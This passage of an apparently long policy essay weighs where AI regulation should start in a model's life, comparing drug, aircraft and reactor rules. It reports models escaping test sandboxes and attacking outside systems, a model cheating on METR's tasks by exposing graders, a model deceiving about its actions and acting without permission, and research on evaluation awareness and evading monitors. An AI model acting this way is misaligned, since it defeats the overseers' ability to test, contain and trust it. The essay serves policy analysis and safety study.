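| Start of training | None | New York: disclosure statement on file | Notice to the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will pass the threshold | None specific to this stage |
| Training and testing | Developer may ask whether the model is covered | Framework must cover security of unreleased weights | Code: assessments at set points | OpenAI: safeguards during development at "critical" level |
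| First internal use | None | No separate event; framework must cover internal risks | Disputed | Anthropic: 24-hour review before agentic use of Mythos Preview |
| Extensive internal use | None | Company's own review; summaries to the state, normally every three months | Disputed; code calls for new assessments when tools or access change | Google DeepMind: safety case for large-scale use at certain research capability levels |
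| Release to selected partners | Voluntary government access for up to 30 days beforehand | Transparency report, before or at release | Full model duties if the model is supplied in the EU | OpenAI: safeguards before release at "high" level |
| General release | Nothing further | Report due if the company has not already published one | As for partners | Google DeepMind: safety case at certain capability levels |

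The lower rows of the table have more entries. Where a rule does apply to internal use, the company usually decides when the event has happened and what counts as meeting the condition.

### Bills in Congress

Several federal proposals would change this, though Congress had passed none of them by early November 2026. On 16 October Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing lawmakers its own draft bill. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the bill would let the government block a model's release or use only if a catastrophe was foreseeable and imminent, with the same casualty and damage thresholds as California's law. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to go to a federal judge in Washington, and no other agency could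 suspend development, deployment or internal use.

Anthropic's draft covers internal use, which most earlier federal proposals did not. For example, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a Senate bill from September 2025, would have banned deployment without compliance, but Kwon and Casper note that it defined deployment as release outside the developer's custody. But Anthropic's draft would let the government stop a model only after someone has found an imminent danger. It would not make the developer wait before any particular event. The burden of proof would also fall on the government, which would have to show a danger, whereas the FDA requires a drug sponsor to show that a trial is reasonably safe.

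Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the draft could make it legally harder to keep a dangerous model off the market. The June export controls give this argument some support, because export law has no threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable", though weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a House bill that would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models. Anthropic soon said that it would revise the draft, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. On 5 November, Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) described the draft as an early, private one that would override some state AI laws, possibly including the internal-use summaries.

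Senator Bernie Sanders has suggested 20-year prison terms for developing superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), which would move the trigger point back to development. Members of Congress are also working to require kill switches for the most powerful models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill*.

### Whether to hold back public release

Because so many duties start at release, a developer or government worried about a model will tend to delay its release without restricting internal use. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a summer 2026 essay on a blog of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, argues that this may do more harm than good.

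The essay describes a cycle in which a company uses a model internally to do AI research and help build a more capable successor, then releases the successor. If the successor wants to take control from humans and is able to, it does so. If not, the company puts it to work on the next model and the cycle repeats. The catastrophe in this story happens after a release, but by then the earlier model has already shaped its successor's goals, so a check at release might come too late. A model that capable could behave well under testing, work to get itself released, or escape, and competition would add to the pressure to release it.

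The essay also argues that delaying release does harm. While only a company's staff can use a model, the public and officials fall behind in understanding what AI can do, the few people with access gain power over everyone else, and outside safety researchers have to work with weaker models. It argues that release to a few selected partners misses most of the benefits of full release. The essay tentatively advises against delaying public release without also slowing development and internal use. For models close to automating AI research, it goes further and suggests that companies release them publicly before using them for their own research. Drug and aircraft regulators work in the opposite order, exposing a few people first so that the many who follow face a smaller risk.

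The essay acknowledges that delaying a model's release probably reduces misuse, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks, over the following weeks and months, though the longer-term effect is less clear. Releasing a model also lets rival companies use it to speed up their own research, which the essay calls plausibly the biggest drawback. Another objection is that a government that learns to delay releases may later find it easier to delay internal use.

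There are good practical reasons to check models at release. Release gives strangers access to the model, and a company that publishes the weights can never take them back. Limiting Mythos Preview to selected partners gave defenders time to find and fix software flaws before attackers had the same tool. Regulators can also see a release happen. Kwon and Casper point out that users, researchers, competitors and journalists all produce information about a model on the market, but outsiders learn about a model in internal use only if the company or an insider speaks up.

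Checks at release also need not cause much delay. SB 53 lets a company publish its report on the day of release and requires no one's approval, although the essay lists it among the rules that could widen the gap between internal and public models. For a company that already writes system cards, the extra delay should be small. The federal order's 30 days could have fit within the six weeks between Mythos Preview's first internal use and its announcement, if Anthropic had given the government access while running its own tests. Most of the gap in that case came from Anthropic's decision not to release the model generally.

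The essay's rule would allow a long delay before release, provided that the company also held back internal use. In *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, a brief for the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, Toh (2026) likewise wants safeguards to cover both public releases and risky uses "behind closed doors". No rule in force links a delayed release to limits on internal use, so a developer that postpones a release for safety reasons may keep using the same model internally for as long as it likes.

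## Which event in a model's life matches the first dose, the first flight and fuel loading

Regulators had different reasons for choosing their trigger points. The first dose is the first time a drug can hurt a volunteer, and the first flight is the first time an aircraft can hurt its crew or people below. Loading fuel into a reactor hurts nobody, but it makes an accidental chain reaction possible for the first time. The matching event for a frontier model could therefore be when it first puts people at risk, or slightly earlier, when an accident first becomes possible.

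The industrial events also all happen in places that an inspector can visit, and normally only because the developer has decided to go ahead. For each candidate event in a model's life, useful questions are who first faces a risk, what nobody can undo afterwards, and whether an inspector could anticipate the event.

### Six candidate events

| Event | Who first faces a risk | What is hard to undo | What an inspector could check |
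|---|---|---|---|
| End of training | Nobody new | Little, since the weights already exist as checkpoints | Training records, or a fingerprint of the weights |
| First use by staff | A few employees | Little, if the model only produces text | Access logs |
| First use with tools or network access | Anyone whose computers the model can reach | Deleted files, sent messages, copied data | Permissions and network settings |
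| Company-wide use | All staff, and customers who get the results | The company's reliance on the model's work | The date on which most staff got access |
| Use in building the next model | Everyone whom the next model affects | Whatever went into the next model's training | Records of which model did which work |
| Access for partners | The partners and their customers | Little, unless the company hands over the weights | Contracts, and the partners themselves |

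A new aircraft needs no airworthiness certificate until it flies, and a trained model that nobody is running is in a similar position. By that logic, the end of training is too early to be a trigger point, unless a stored model is dangerous in a way that a parked aircraft is not.

First use by staff resembles the first dose in that a few people who know the product is untried start to use it. But a drug volunteer personally takes the risk, after reading about it and signing a consent form, while an employee who asks a model to explain some code risks very little. The people the model might harm are mostly outside the company and haven't agreed to the risk.

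Giving a model tools and network access comes much closer to a first flight. A model that has them can make mistakes that reach strangers' computers, whereas a model without them only produces text, which does nothing until a person or a program acts on it. Anthropic set its 24-hour review of Mythos Preview at this point. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report, says OpenAI also sees risk rise here, since employees can let a model in internal use reach the wider internet, the company's messages and code, and its internal infrastructure. An inspector could check these permissions, but a rule would have to say how much access counts, because one model may be able to read a single internal website while another can send messages to anyone.

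Company-wide use is more like the step from a Phase 1 trial to a large one, because more people use the product in more situations and rarer problems appear. It is also fairly easy to date. Brinton's November 2026 post, *If it's not safe for the public*, reproduces a METR chart that dates each internal version of Anthropic's models by the day when most employees could use it. A legal threshold of "most employees" would be clearer than California's "extensively". But that threshold would come late, after the model had already done work for a smaller group, perhaps with tools.

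Using a model to build its successor has no close industrial counterpart. A prototype aircraft supplies test data for the next design, but it does not do the engineering. Kwon and Casper call internal use "upstream" of public release, because the work a company gives its internal models helps determine what it later releases. Brinton would let companies use only publicly released models for their own research, so that outsiders could see what was driving progress. Brinton calculates that Anthropic's internal models were on average about five points ahead of its public ones on a capability index between late February and late September 2026. The AI Futures Project has suggested a variant in which only models trained at least nine months earlier could do or assist with AI research.

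Anyone can recognise a first dose or a first flight, whatever its purpose. A rule that depends on what a model is used for would be harder to police. The same coding agent might fix the staff holiday calendar and the training software on the same day, and an inspector could tell the two uses apart only from the company's records.

Partner access is the easiest event for outsiders to see, and it resembles the market-survey flights in which customers' pilots try an uncertified aircraft. A company that runs the model on its own servers can revoke that access. But this is the last of the six events, and a model may never reach it.

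In exposure and reversibility, a model's first use with tools or network access is the best match, and it closely parallels the first flight. If the trigger is set just before the company connects the tools, it also resembles fuel loading. The match is weaker on timing. Boeing finishes building a prototype before flying it, and Southern Nuclear finished Vogtle Unit 3 before loading the fuel. An AI company, however, gives a model tools during reinforcement learning, while it is still changing the weights, and again during capability evaluations.

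### Waiting after the end of training

One advantage of a trigger point at the end of training would be that the weights have stopped changing, so test results apply to exactly the model that people will use. For a similar reason, the FDA wants to know how a sponsor makes its drug, since animal studies are weak evidence of safety if the volunteers receive a different substance.

The closest proposal is in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), a LessWrong forum post. Before staff could use a checkpoint for anything except safety testing, the developer would have to send an auditor its hash, a short fingerprint computed from the exact weights, and then wait a fixed number of days. Changing a single weight changes the hash, so the developer could not quietly swap in a different model after the tests. The wait would start at 10 calendar days and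 might rise to 90, because more capable models have begun to show problems that testers rarely find quickly, such as those that appear when many agents work together or when a task runs for a long time.

A family of models would fall under the rule as soon as any of its checkpoints was substantially more capable than the last model to complete the wait. Models below a fixed level of capability would be exempt. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named checkpoint early, for instance if a model were already doing damage and a corrected version could counter it.

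The effect of a waiting period depends heavily on its length. If Anthropic had filed the hash of Mythos Preview on 23 February 2026, at about the time its 24-hour review began, a 10-day wait would have moved internal use from 24 February to 5 March. A 90-day wait would have moved it to 24 May, almost seven weeks after the company announced the model.

Strictly, the trigger point here is first staff use, and the waiting period starts when a checkpoint is ready. The developer could keep training during the wait, so staff would always work with a version some days behind the newest one. annawang considered blocking further training as well but decided against it for two reasons. Developers would submit fewer checkpoints for testing if each one held up training. Researchers would also keep improving their methods during the delay, so the next run might bring a larger jump in ability, an effect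 known as algorithmic overhang.

A longer wait does not help if testers examine the wrong version. *We need 3rd party training run assessments* says that testing only the final checkpoint makes sense if testers can reliably detect scheming there. A model is scheming if it covertly pursues goals its developer did not intend. Earlier checkpoints may show signs of scheming that the final one does not, so the post proposes that outsiders assess the whole training run. It presents this as likely but very uncertain, and says that neither method would work if scheming were undetectable at every stage.

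Other proposals put a trigger point before training. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes an approval scheme for frontier AI in which a developer would need an agency's permission for a training run, and inspectors would check during the run that the developer was following the agreed safety and security methods. The agency could also pause a run that was going much better than forecast, for example if the model already matched the best in the world a third of the way through training and was still expected to improve substantially. Because a pause would delay them, developers would have a reason to forecast accurately. *Why we should regulate AI before deployment*, from the European think tank CFG, goes further and proposes that governments define which systems are too risky to develop at all.

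### The incidents of 2026

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face announced that it had detected an autonomous attack on its systems, and days later OpenAI revealed that its models were responsible (Hiscott and Hendrycks 2026, *AISN #78*). According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the company was evaluating the models internally with reduced safeguards so that testers could see the full extent of the risk, and nobody had instructed the models to target Hugging Face.

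Rules triggered by company-wide use or partner access would not have covered this, because the models were not doing the company's ordinary work. A waiting period like annawang's would not have covered it either, because it allows safety testing from the start. Only a rule about tools and network access would have applied, and only if it counted evaluations as use.

Anthropic's incidents also occurred during testing. Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026, in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, that three of the company's models had broken into real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, the earliest in April. One of the three was an internal model. A rule triggered by the company's decision to connect a model to the internet might not have helped, since the testers seem to have believed they were running a contained exercise.

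Aviation has had a similar but much rarer case. In January 1974 the prototype of the F-16 fighter was supposed to make only a fast run along the ground. It began to rock from side to side and drift off the runway, and the pilot judged it safer to take off. He landed six minutes later. This first flight was unplanned, but everyone at the airfield could see it. By contrast, a model that slips out of a test environment may leave traces that nobody reads for days or weeks.

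OpenAI's next incident came at an even earlier stage. On 20 September a research model still in training gained limited access to the internet and reached a public chatbot service, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models and paused their use with tools. It resumed training on 1 October. Of the six candidates, only first use with tools or network access could have applied to a model at this stage, and here too the company had not chosen to give it that access.

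OpenAI has also held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, gives this as an example of taking more time to meet the company's safety standards. The pre-release check worked as intended, but holding back a release does not settle what staff may do with the model in the meantime. As an Anthropic spokesperson told Axios, "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" (quoted in IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*).

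These cases do not prove that testing and training are the most dangerous stages, because they come from two companies and evaluations may receive more scrutiny than everyday use. California's attorney general, who sued OpenAI in November, says the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Still, the known cases show that a trigger point at the end of training, or at the first practical use by staff, can come after harm to outsiders.

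### Does the block hold?

Under the NRC's microreactor decision, a fuelled reactor is not in operation until someone removes the features that block a chain reaction. A model without tools or network access seems similarly complete but not yet running. By this analogy, a company could train a model, store it and even question it, and would reach the trigger point only when it connected the model to anything outside.

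The comparison depends on how reliable the block is. The NRC staff wanted one that only deliberate work would remove. The barriers around the models at Hugging Face and in the September training run did not meet that standard, because the models got out without anyone removing the barriers on purpose.

OpenAI has since built something closer to the NRC's idea. It describes sandboxes that restrict what a model may do, virtual machines that separate the model's work from the underlying computer, and network barriers that cut the whole cluster off from the internet. It also keeps monitoring the models, because it concluded from the Hugging Face attack that it should not rely on sandboxing alone. Before resuming training in October, the company had teams of its own agents try to break out. The agents found previously unknown flaws, including one in a data compression tool that several popular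 web systems use, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws, and finding them was the purpose of the exercise. But they show how much the block depends on software that the company did not write. Several barriers that share a faulty component can fail together, and the NRC staff wanted designers to plan for that kind of failure. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, also reported in October that their pilot review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had repaired everything affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

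A lock on a control rod is also easier to design than a sandbox. The physical properties of uranium don't change from one reactor design to the next, so an engineer can calculate once how strong the lock must be. Models get better at hacking with each generation, so a sandbox that contained last year's model may not contain this year's.

Reactor operators can also start at low power, whereas OpenAI ran the evaluations that led to the Hugging Face attack with fewer safeguards than its customers would have encountered.

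A model that can only produce text for a few testers is easier to contain, and the comparison holds fairly well for it. Even then, a person can carry out what the text recommends. *Beware delaying public deployment* says a very capable model could persuade people to deploy it, and suggests that some models may therefore be too dangerous to train. No incident so far shows a model doing this. In any case, a company that wants its models to write and run programs cannot finish training them in text alone.

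### Theft before use, and training as operation

None of the industrial trigger points accounts well for two features of AI. Thieves can profit from a model before its developer has used it, and they can copy its weights without limit. A stolen prototype aircraft is only one aircraft, and a stolen batch of an experimental drug runs out. The developer of a stolen model may not notice the theft, because it still has the original. METR therefore considers training less reversible than use, which a company can stop.

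The nuclear rules come closest to covering the risk of theft before use, because holding fuel requires its own licence. But the NRC did not require full security at Vogtle until just before fuel loading. A new model may be most valuable to thieves just after training, when no rival has a comparable model, so an AI security rule would have to apply in full from the first checkpoint worth stealing.

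The comparison also fits poorly because training can be a form of operation. Workers can build a reactor without starting a chain reaction, and an aircraft without flying it. A model in reinforcement learning, however, is already running commands on computers. *Breaking down the training deployment dichotomy* lists other cases that blur the boundary between training and deployment. A company may keep changing the weights of a model already in use, and a failure during training can be expensive, as when a robot damages itself while learning to move.

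OpenAI has come close to accepting this view. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which the company published on 28 September during its pause, argues that developers should have to prepare structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would amount to a safety case, though OpenAI calls that a goal to work towards and doubts that it can be as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI's November account describes three stages (research in sandboxes, practical work by employees, and access for outsiders) with a safety review before a model advances to the next. Together, the two documents describe trigger points before reinforcement learning continues, before staff use and before release.

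OpenAI's most recent proposal drops the stages. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report of 1 December, describes a plan by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's leaders, under which companies would have to prove they had adequate safeguards each time a model was about to pass a set level of capability. A model can reach such a level at any point in its life, including halfway through training, so the overlap between training and use does not matter.

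The NRC's precedent for this is reactor start-up, when the operator raises the power in steps and reviews the results before each increase. But instruments measure power the same way at every plant. OpenAI suggests relying partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that laboratories cannot easily compare perplexity values, and that perplexity does not capture improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's published figures, because they come from its internal code. The plan also leaves open who would enforce the thresholds.

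An inspector would need access to the company's systems to see any of these events. Kwon and Casper contrast AI with nuclear plants, where NRC inspectors work on site and can see live monitoring data, and with drug trials, where the FDA receives protocols and results before and during testing. They add that an internal AI system has no clear boundaries, since it may call on other models, change the code they depend on and start new training runs. A single check, such as a periodic audit, would miss risks that arise from these activities in combination.

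OpenAI's agreements with four outside evaluators, announced in November, show that a company can let outsiders see some of this. Depending on the assessment, the evaluators can get checkpoints, training data and access to monitoring systems. According to ITPro, METR will examine the company's largest reinforcement learning run, and staff from Goodfire, a firm that studies the inner workings of models, will analyse models at OpenAI during training. Evaluators with this access could probably tell when a run with tools was about to start. But these are contracts with OpenAI, which signed them partly because of political pressure and a voluntary accord with the White House, and nothing obliges other developers to offer the same access.

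### Rules that begin with possession or testing

The problems of theft and early operation help to explain why Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research focused mainly on the regulation of dangerous pathogens, new chemicals and new pesticides. They chose these because accidents with them, like the AI accidents they feared, can do great damage, spread fast and be hard to remedy. A pathogen that escapes from a laboratory can infect people with no connection to the research, whereas a failed first dose harms the people who took the drug.

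Possession is the trigger point for pathogens. Nobody in the United States may hold or use the most dangerous ones, such as the Ebola virus or the bacterium that causes anthrax, without a certificate of registration from the Department of Health and Human Services. The rule applies to universities and government agencies as well as companies, and whatever the purpose. To get the certificate, a laboratory must submit three plans:

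- a security plan, which covers the building, the inventory and the computer systems;
- a biosafety plan for handling the organisms safely;
- an incident response plan.

The laboratory must also undergo a security risk assessment by the Attorney General. These requirements apply even when no experiment is imminent, so they are a much better fit than the first dose for something that can cause harm simply by being stolen. Weights also resemble a virus in that a thief with one copy can make more.

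New chemicals have trigger points at two further stages. Before a manufacturer exposes employees or anyone else to a substance it is studying in small quantities, it must assess the health risks from the data it holds and tell those people about the risks, but it does not need the EPA's permission. To try the substance out on a few potential customers, which the regulations call test marketing, it normally needs an EPA exemption and must show that the trial will not present an unreasonable risk to health or the environment. The application must state the maximum quantity, how many people will receive the substance, how many may be exposed to it and how long the trial will last.

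For pesticides, the trigger point is the field trial, because it releases the product into the open, where it can affect plants and animals it wasn't meant to treat. The AI equivalent would be an evaluation that could reach real systems. The July attack on Hugging Face happened during such an evaluation.

Stix and colleagues adapt parts of these rules for AI companies. They model their proposal for internal usage policies, which would set who may use a model and for what, on the caps on test marketing. They also draw on the incident response plans for pathogens to recommend that companies and governments prepare together for emergencies. A company would have to act only when a specified warning sign appeared. That is much weaker than the rules on pathogens, which apply whether or not a laboratory sees warning signs.

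The pathogen model also has a weakness as a guide for AI. The government can list Ebola and anthrax because scientists already know what they do. A developer discovers what a new model can do only by training and testing it, so a list of dangerous models would always be out of date. A new model is more like a new chemical, whose effects nobody knows at first. Lawmakers have used computing power instead of a list, which at least lets a developer work out before training whether a rule will cover its model. New York's disclosure statement comes closest to registration, but it contains names and addresses, while a laboratory that wants to keep anthrax must submit a security plan.

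## What can be shown to be safe before first use

A developer seeking permission to deploy a new AI model would have to submit evidence of its safety before anyone had used it. Drug companies, aircraft builders and reactor owners face the same difficulty, and each has a method for predicting what will happen in first use from tests on something else or under milder conditions.

### How a dose calculation or a load test predicts

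Drug companies convert animal results to a human dose by body surface area, then divide by at least 10. Aircraft engineers calculate the limit load, the heaviest load a wing should ever meet in service, and the rules for large aircraft require the structure to hold 1.5 times that without failing. In an upward manoeuvre the limit load is at least 2.5 times the load in level flight, so the wing must hold at least 3.75 times the level-flight load.

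In February 2006, Airbus engineers bent the wings of an A380 test airframe upward until one broke, at about 1.45 times the limit load. That was roughly 3 per cent short of the required 1.5 times, and Airbus had to strengthen the wing. Still, the calculation of the wing's strength had been nearly right, and other A380s had been flying since April 2005 on the basis of that calculation and gentler tests. Tests on a ground rig can substitute for flight because the metal bends the same way in both.

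A reactor's owner works through a list of possible accidents, such as a break in the largest cooling pipe, and calculates whether the plant would stay within set limits, such as a maximum of 2,200°F (about 1,200°C) for the metal tubes around the fuel. Inspections then confirm that the plant was built as analysed. The method depends on a good list. Before 1979 analysts concentrated on large breaks, but the Three Mile Island accident grew out of a valve that stuck open and operators who misread what was happening.

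| Technology | Evidence before first use | Link from the test to real use | A case where the link failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | Animal toxicology and a scaled dose | Body surface area, with a safety factor of 10 or more | TGN1412 acted differently in monkeys |
| Aircraft | Ground tests and structural analysis | The same forces act in the rig and in the air, with a factor of 1.5 on loads | Gulfstream misjudged how a wing stalls near the ground |
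| Reactor | Completed inspections and a safety analysis | Known physics, checked again at low power | Three Mile Island |
| Frontier model | Capability evaluations, alignment tests, sometimes a safety case | No agreed method | Models that recognise a test or cheat on it |

Developers can measure a model in many ways, but no formula converts test scores into a rate of harm in use, so nobody knows how large a safety margin to add. Testers also have less idea where to look for harm than drug reviewers, who have decades of experience with the ways drugs can cause it, as Carpenter and Ezell (2024) point out in *An FDA for AI?*.

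### Measuring what a model can do

METR runs one of the main capability evaluations. It gives a model more than 100 programming tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, then calculates the model's "50% time horizon", the length of task the model completes half the time, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

METR (2026) tried this in June on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and caught it cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the tests that would grade it. In another it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR worked out the time horizon in three ways:

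- 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, which is METR's normal rule (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours);
- 71 hours if METR discards the attempts that involved cheating (13 to 11,400 hours);
- over 270 hours if cheating counts as success, far beyond the range that the tasks can measure reliably.

The choice of scoring rule changes the estimate by a factor of at least 24, more than the whole safety factor in a typical first drug dose. The upper end of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

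It is hard to say which rule is right. Counting cheating as failure treats the model as unable to do the task, when it may have found a shorter route. Breaking into a grader is also a skill that matters for security. But counting cheating as success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

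METR nevertheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research. It relied on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI ability, which both suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. This is a reasonable inference, but the trend is least helpful when ability jumps suddenly, as it did with Claude Mythos Preview, and a check before first use matters most in those cases.

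### Measuring what a model tends to do

A developer cannot learn from a capability evaluation whether a model will use its abilities in ways that nobody wants. Alignment tests are meant to check this, often by putting the model in an invented situation where it could gain by deceiving people. Stix and colleagues recommended testing highly advanced systems for scheming before any internal use.

In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research published a study of "covert actions", such as deliberately withholding or distorting information that a task called for. They trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to reason about written rules against scheming before acting. Across 26 kinds of test, o3's rate of covert action fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent.

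The researchers could not rule out that some of this apparent thirtyfold improvement came from the models recognising the tests. The models' written reasoning often mentioned that they might be in a test. When the researchers altered this reasoning, a model acted covertly less often if it believed someone was testing it, and more often if it did not.

Researchers call a model's ability to tell that it is being tested evaluation awareness. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) summarises work by Needham and colleagues, who found that models' judgements about which scenarios were real correlated strongly with people's. They also identified some of the clues that suggest a test, including vocabulary peculiar to evaluations, a tool for submitting answers, and an oddly formal exchange. Testers can remove clues like these, but probably not all of them.

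The distinction between tests and ordinary requests also shows up in models' internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to tell from that activity which of the two a model was reading. Across 15 models with between 0.27 billion and 70 billion weights, the signal grew with model size. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), probes scored above 0.7 for all six models studied, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A score of 0.7 is well short of perfect, and a probe may pick up differences in style that never affect what the model does. But the OpenAI and Apollo experiment suggests that the difference does affect behaviour in at least some models.

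Unlike an aircraft wing, an AI model may be able to detect that it is being tested. If it behaves better when it recognises a test, a clean result may reflect only its behaviour in tests, and more testing won't help if the model can recognise every test.

Internal tests can give a developer good reason not to release a model. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra after such tests showed that it was more deceptive than its predecessor, including about which actions it had taken, and that it would continue a task without the user's permission. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes an account of this by OpenAI's head of safety systems in the Wall Street Journal. When tests find no such behaviour, the developer still has to ask whether the model was hiding it.

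METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour fairly openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also catch something worse. METR wrote that it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to evade detection, a concern that does not arise when a drug trial finds few side effects. It added that a traditional evaluation before release cannot settle the question, because doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

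### What a clean record rules out

Suppose, though, that the tests do resemble real use. There is still a limit to what a run of good results can prove. Let *p* be the chance that any one run goes wrong. If the runs are independent, the chance of seeing *n* clean runs in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest *p* that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

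(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If six volunteers take a drug without harm, we can say with 95 per cent confidence only that it would harm no more than 39 per cent of the people who take it. After 300 clean test runs of an AI agent, the same upper limit on its failure rate is about 1 per cent. When the number of trials, *n*, is large, the limit is approximately 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

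Now suppose that the company starts 30,000 agents and each does one run:

| Clean runs beforehand | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures to expect in 30,000 runs at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 39% | about 11,800 |
| 300 | 1% | about 300 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | about 30 |
| 90,000 | 0.003% | about 1 |

These are upper limits, and the true rate could be zero. A developer may have other grounds for confidence, such as the record of a similar earlier model, just as a drug company has its animal data. But 300 clean runs cannot by themselves rule out 300 failures. How much that matters depends on the kind of failure, because a company can tolerate 300 badly formatted reports but not 300 break-ins.

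The table also favours the developer by assuming that testers notice every failure. If they catch only half, 300 apparently clean runs are still consistent with a true failure rate of about 2 per cent, or 600 failures among the 30,000 agents. And because the agents are copies of one model, a situation that causes one to fail may cause many to fail at the same time.

The drug trial is acceptable because few people are exposed next, even though its worst plausible rate of harm, 39 per cent, is alarming and much worse by comparison. If the company doses eight more people, that rate would harm about three of them, in a clinic with doctors watching. The company also can't expand quickly, because it has to manufacture the drug and recruit volunteers. TGN1412 harmed every volunteer who received it, but the small size of the trial limited the number to six.

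Once an AI developer has a model's weights and enough computers, it can run thousands of copies on the first day, so it can move from testing to large-scale use as quickly as it likes.

A developer could limit its own rollout by never allowing more runs in a stage than it has already completed without a failure. By the rule of three, each stage would then be unlikely to produce more than about three failures. Starting from 300 clean tests, the developer could allow 300 monitored runs, then 600, then 1,200. After seven stages it would have 38,400 clean runs, enough to justify starting 30,000 at once. This would take weeks if a single run lasts several days, as it can for the most capable agents. Someone or something reliable would also have to check every run.

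### Running a model to find out whether it is safe to run

Developers can learn how an agent behaves only by letting it act, so requiring evidence before first use is partly circular. OpenAI faced this problem in August 2026. After concluding that its Astra models might have critical cyber capability, it required its strictest security for all work involving them and paused a significant number of jobs until it could move them to better-protected systems. It moved safety and alignment work first, but some of the research that would have told the company more about the models still had to wait for the protections.

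A month earlier, OpenAI had tested a new monitoring system before putting a model back into internal use. It replayed a small set of sessions in which the model had misbehaved, this time with the new safeguards on. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged what they missed to be of low severity. This is fairly close to a load test, because it applies a known stress to a new structure, but OpenAI had the recordings only because the model had already misbehaved in use.

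First drug trials and test flights are experiments too, so regulators accept weaker evidence of safety for smaller ones, such as a single small dose or a flight over an empty area.

This reply holds only as far as the experiment is small. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were being evaluated at the time, so tests of capable agents need limits of their own. OpenAI now believes developers should train frontier models without live internet access, which is one such limit.

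Tighter containment makes a test of an AI model safer but probably less informative. Test flights don't have this problem. The air over a desert behaves like the air over a city, so flights in an empty area give good evidence about flights elsewhere. A model tested without internet access is in a different environment from the one in which it will work, and the missing connection may be one more clue that it is in a test.

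### Safety cases for use and for training

Since no single test is enough, several researchers have proposed that developers combine their evidence into one argument, called a safety case. Buhl, Sett and colleagues argued in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) that both companies and governments could use safety cases, as the aviation and nuclear industries already do. A safety case holds only "in a given context", as Feakins, Habli and Morgan put it in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), so a case for a model that only answers questions would no longer hold once the company connected the model to tools.

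Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, applied the idea to decisions about training as well as deployment. They described four kinds of argument that a developer could make:

- the model is incapable of causing a catastrophe;
- controls around the model are strong enough to prevent one;
- the model could cause one but is trustworthy;
- credible AI advisers, more capable than people, judge the model safe.

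The argument from incapability is the simplest and the nearest to a load test, since a model that can't find software flaws can't exploit them. It weakens as models improve, and OpenAI could no longer make it for cyberattacks with Astra. The argument from trustworthiness requires alignment tests that a model can't recognize as tests, and OpenAI wrote in November that it could not yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm. An argument that relies on AI advisers would require a safety case for the advisers too. The remaining argument is from controls, and OpenAI says it relies most on sandboxes and monitoring during training.

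Researchers at Anthropic wrote in 2024 that a safety case should ideally put an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe from training or deploying a model. They thought a mathematical guarantee was probably infeasible, and expected that a full case could run to hundreds of pages, about the length of a short investigational new drug application. By the rule of three, showing that an event happens in fewer than one in 10,000 runs takes about 30,000 runs without it, and a one-in-10,000 chance of catastrophe per run would be far too high. A safety case would therefore have to rely mostly on reasoning rather than test runs.

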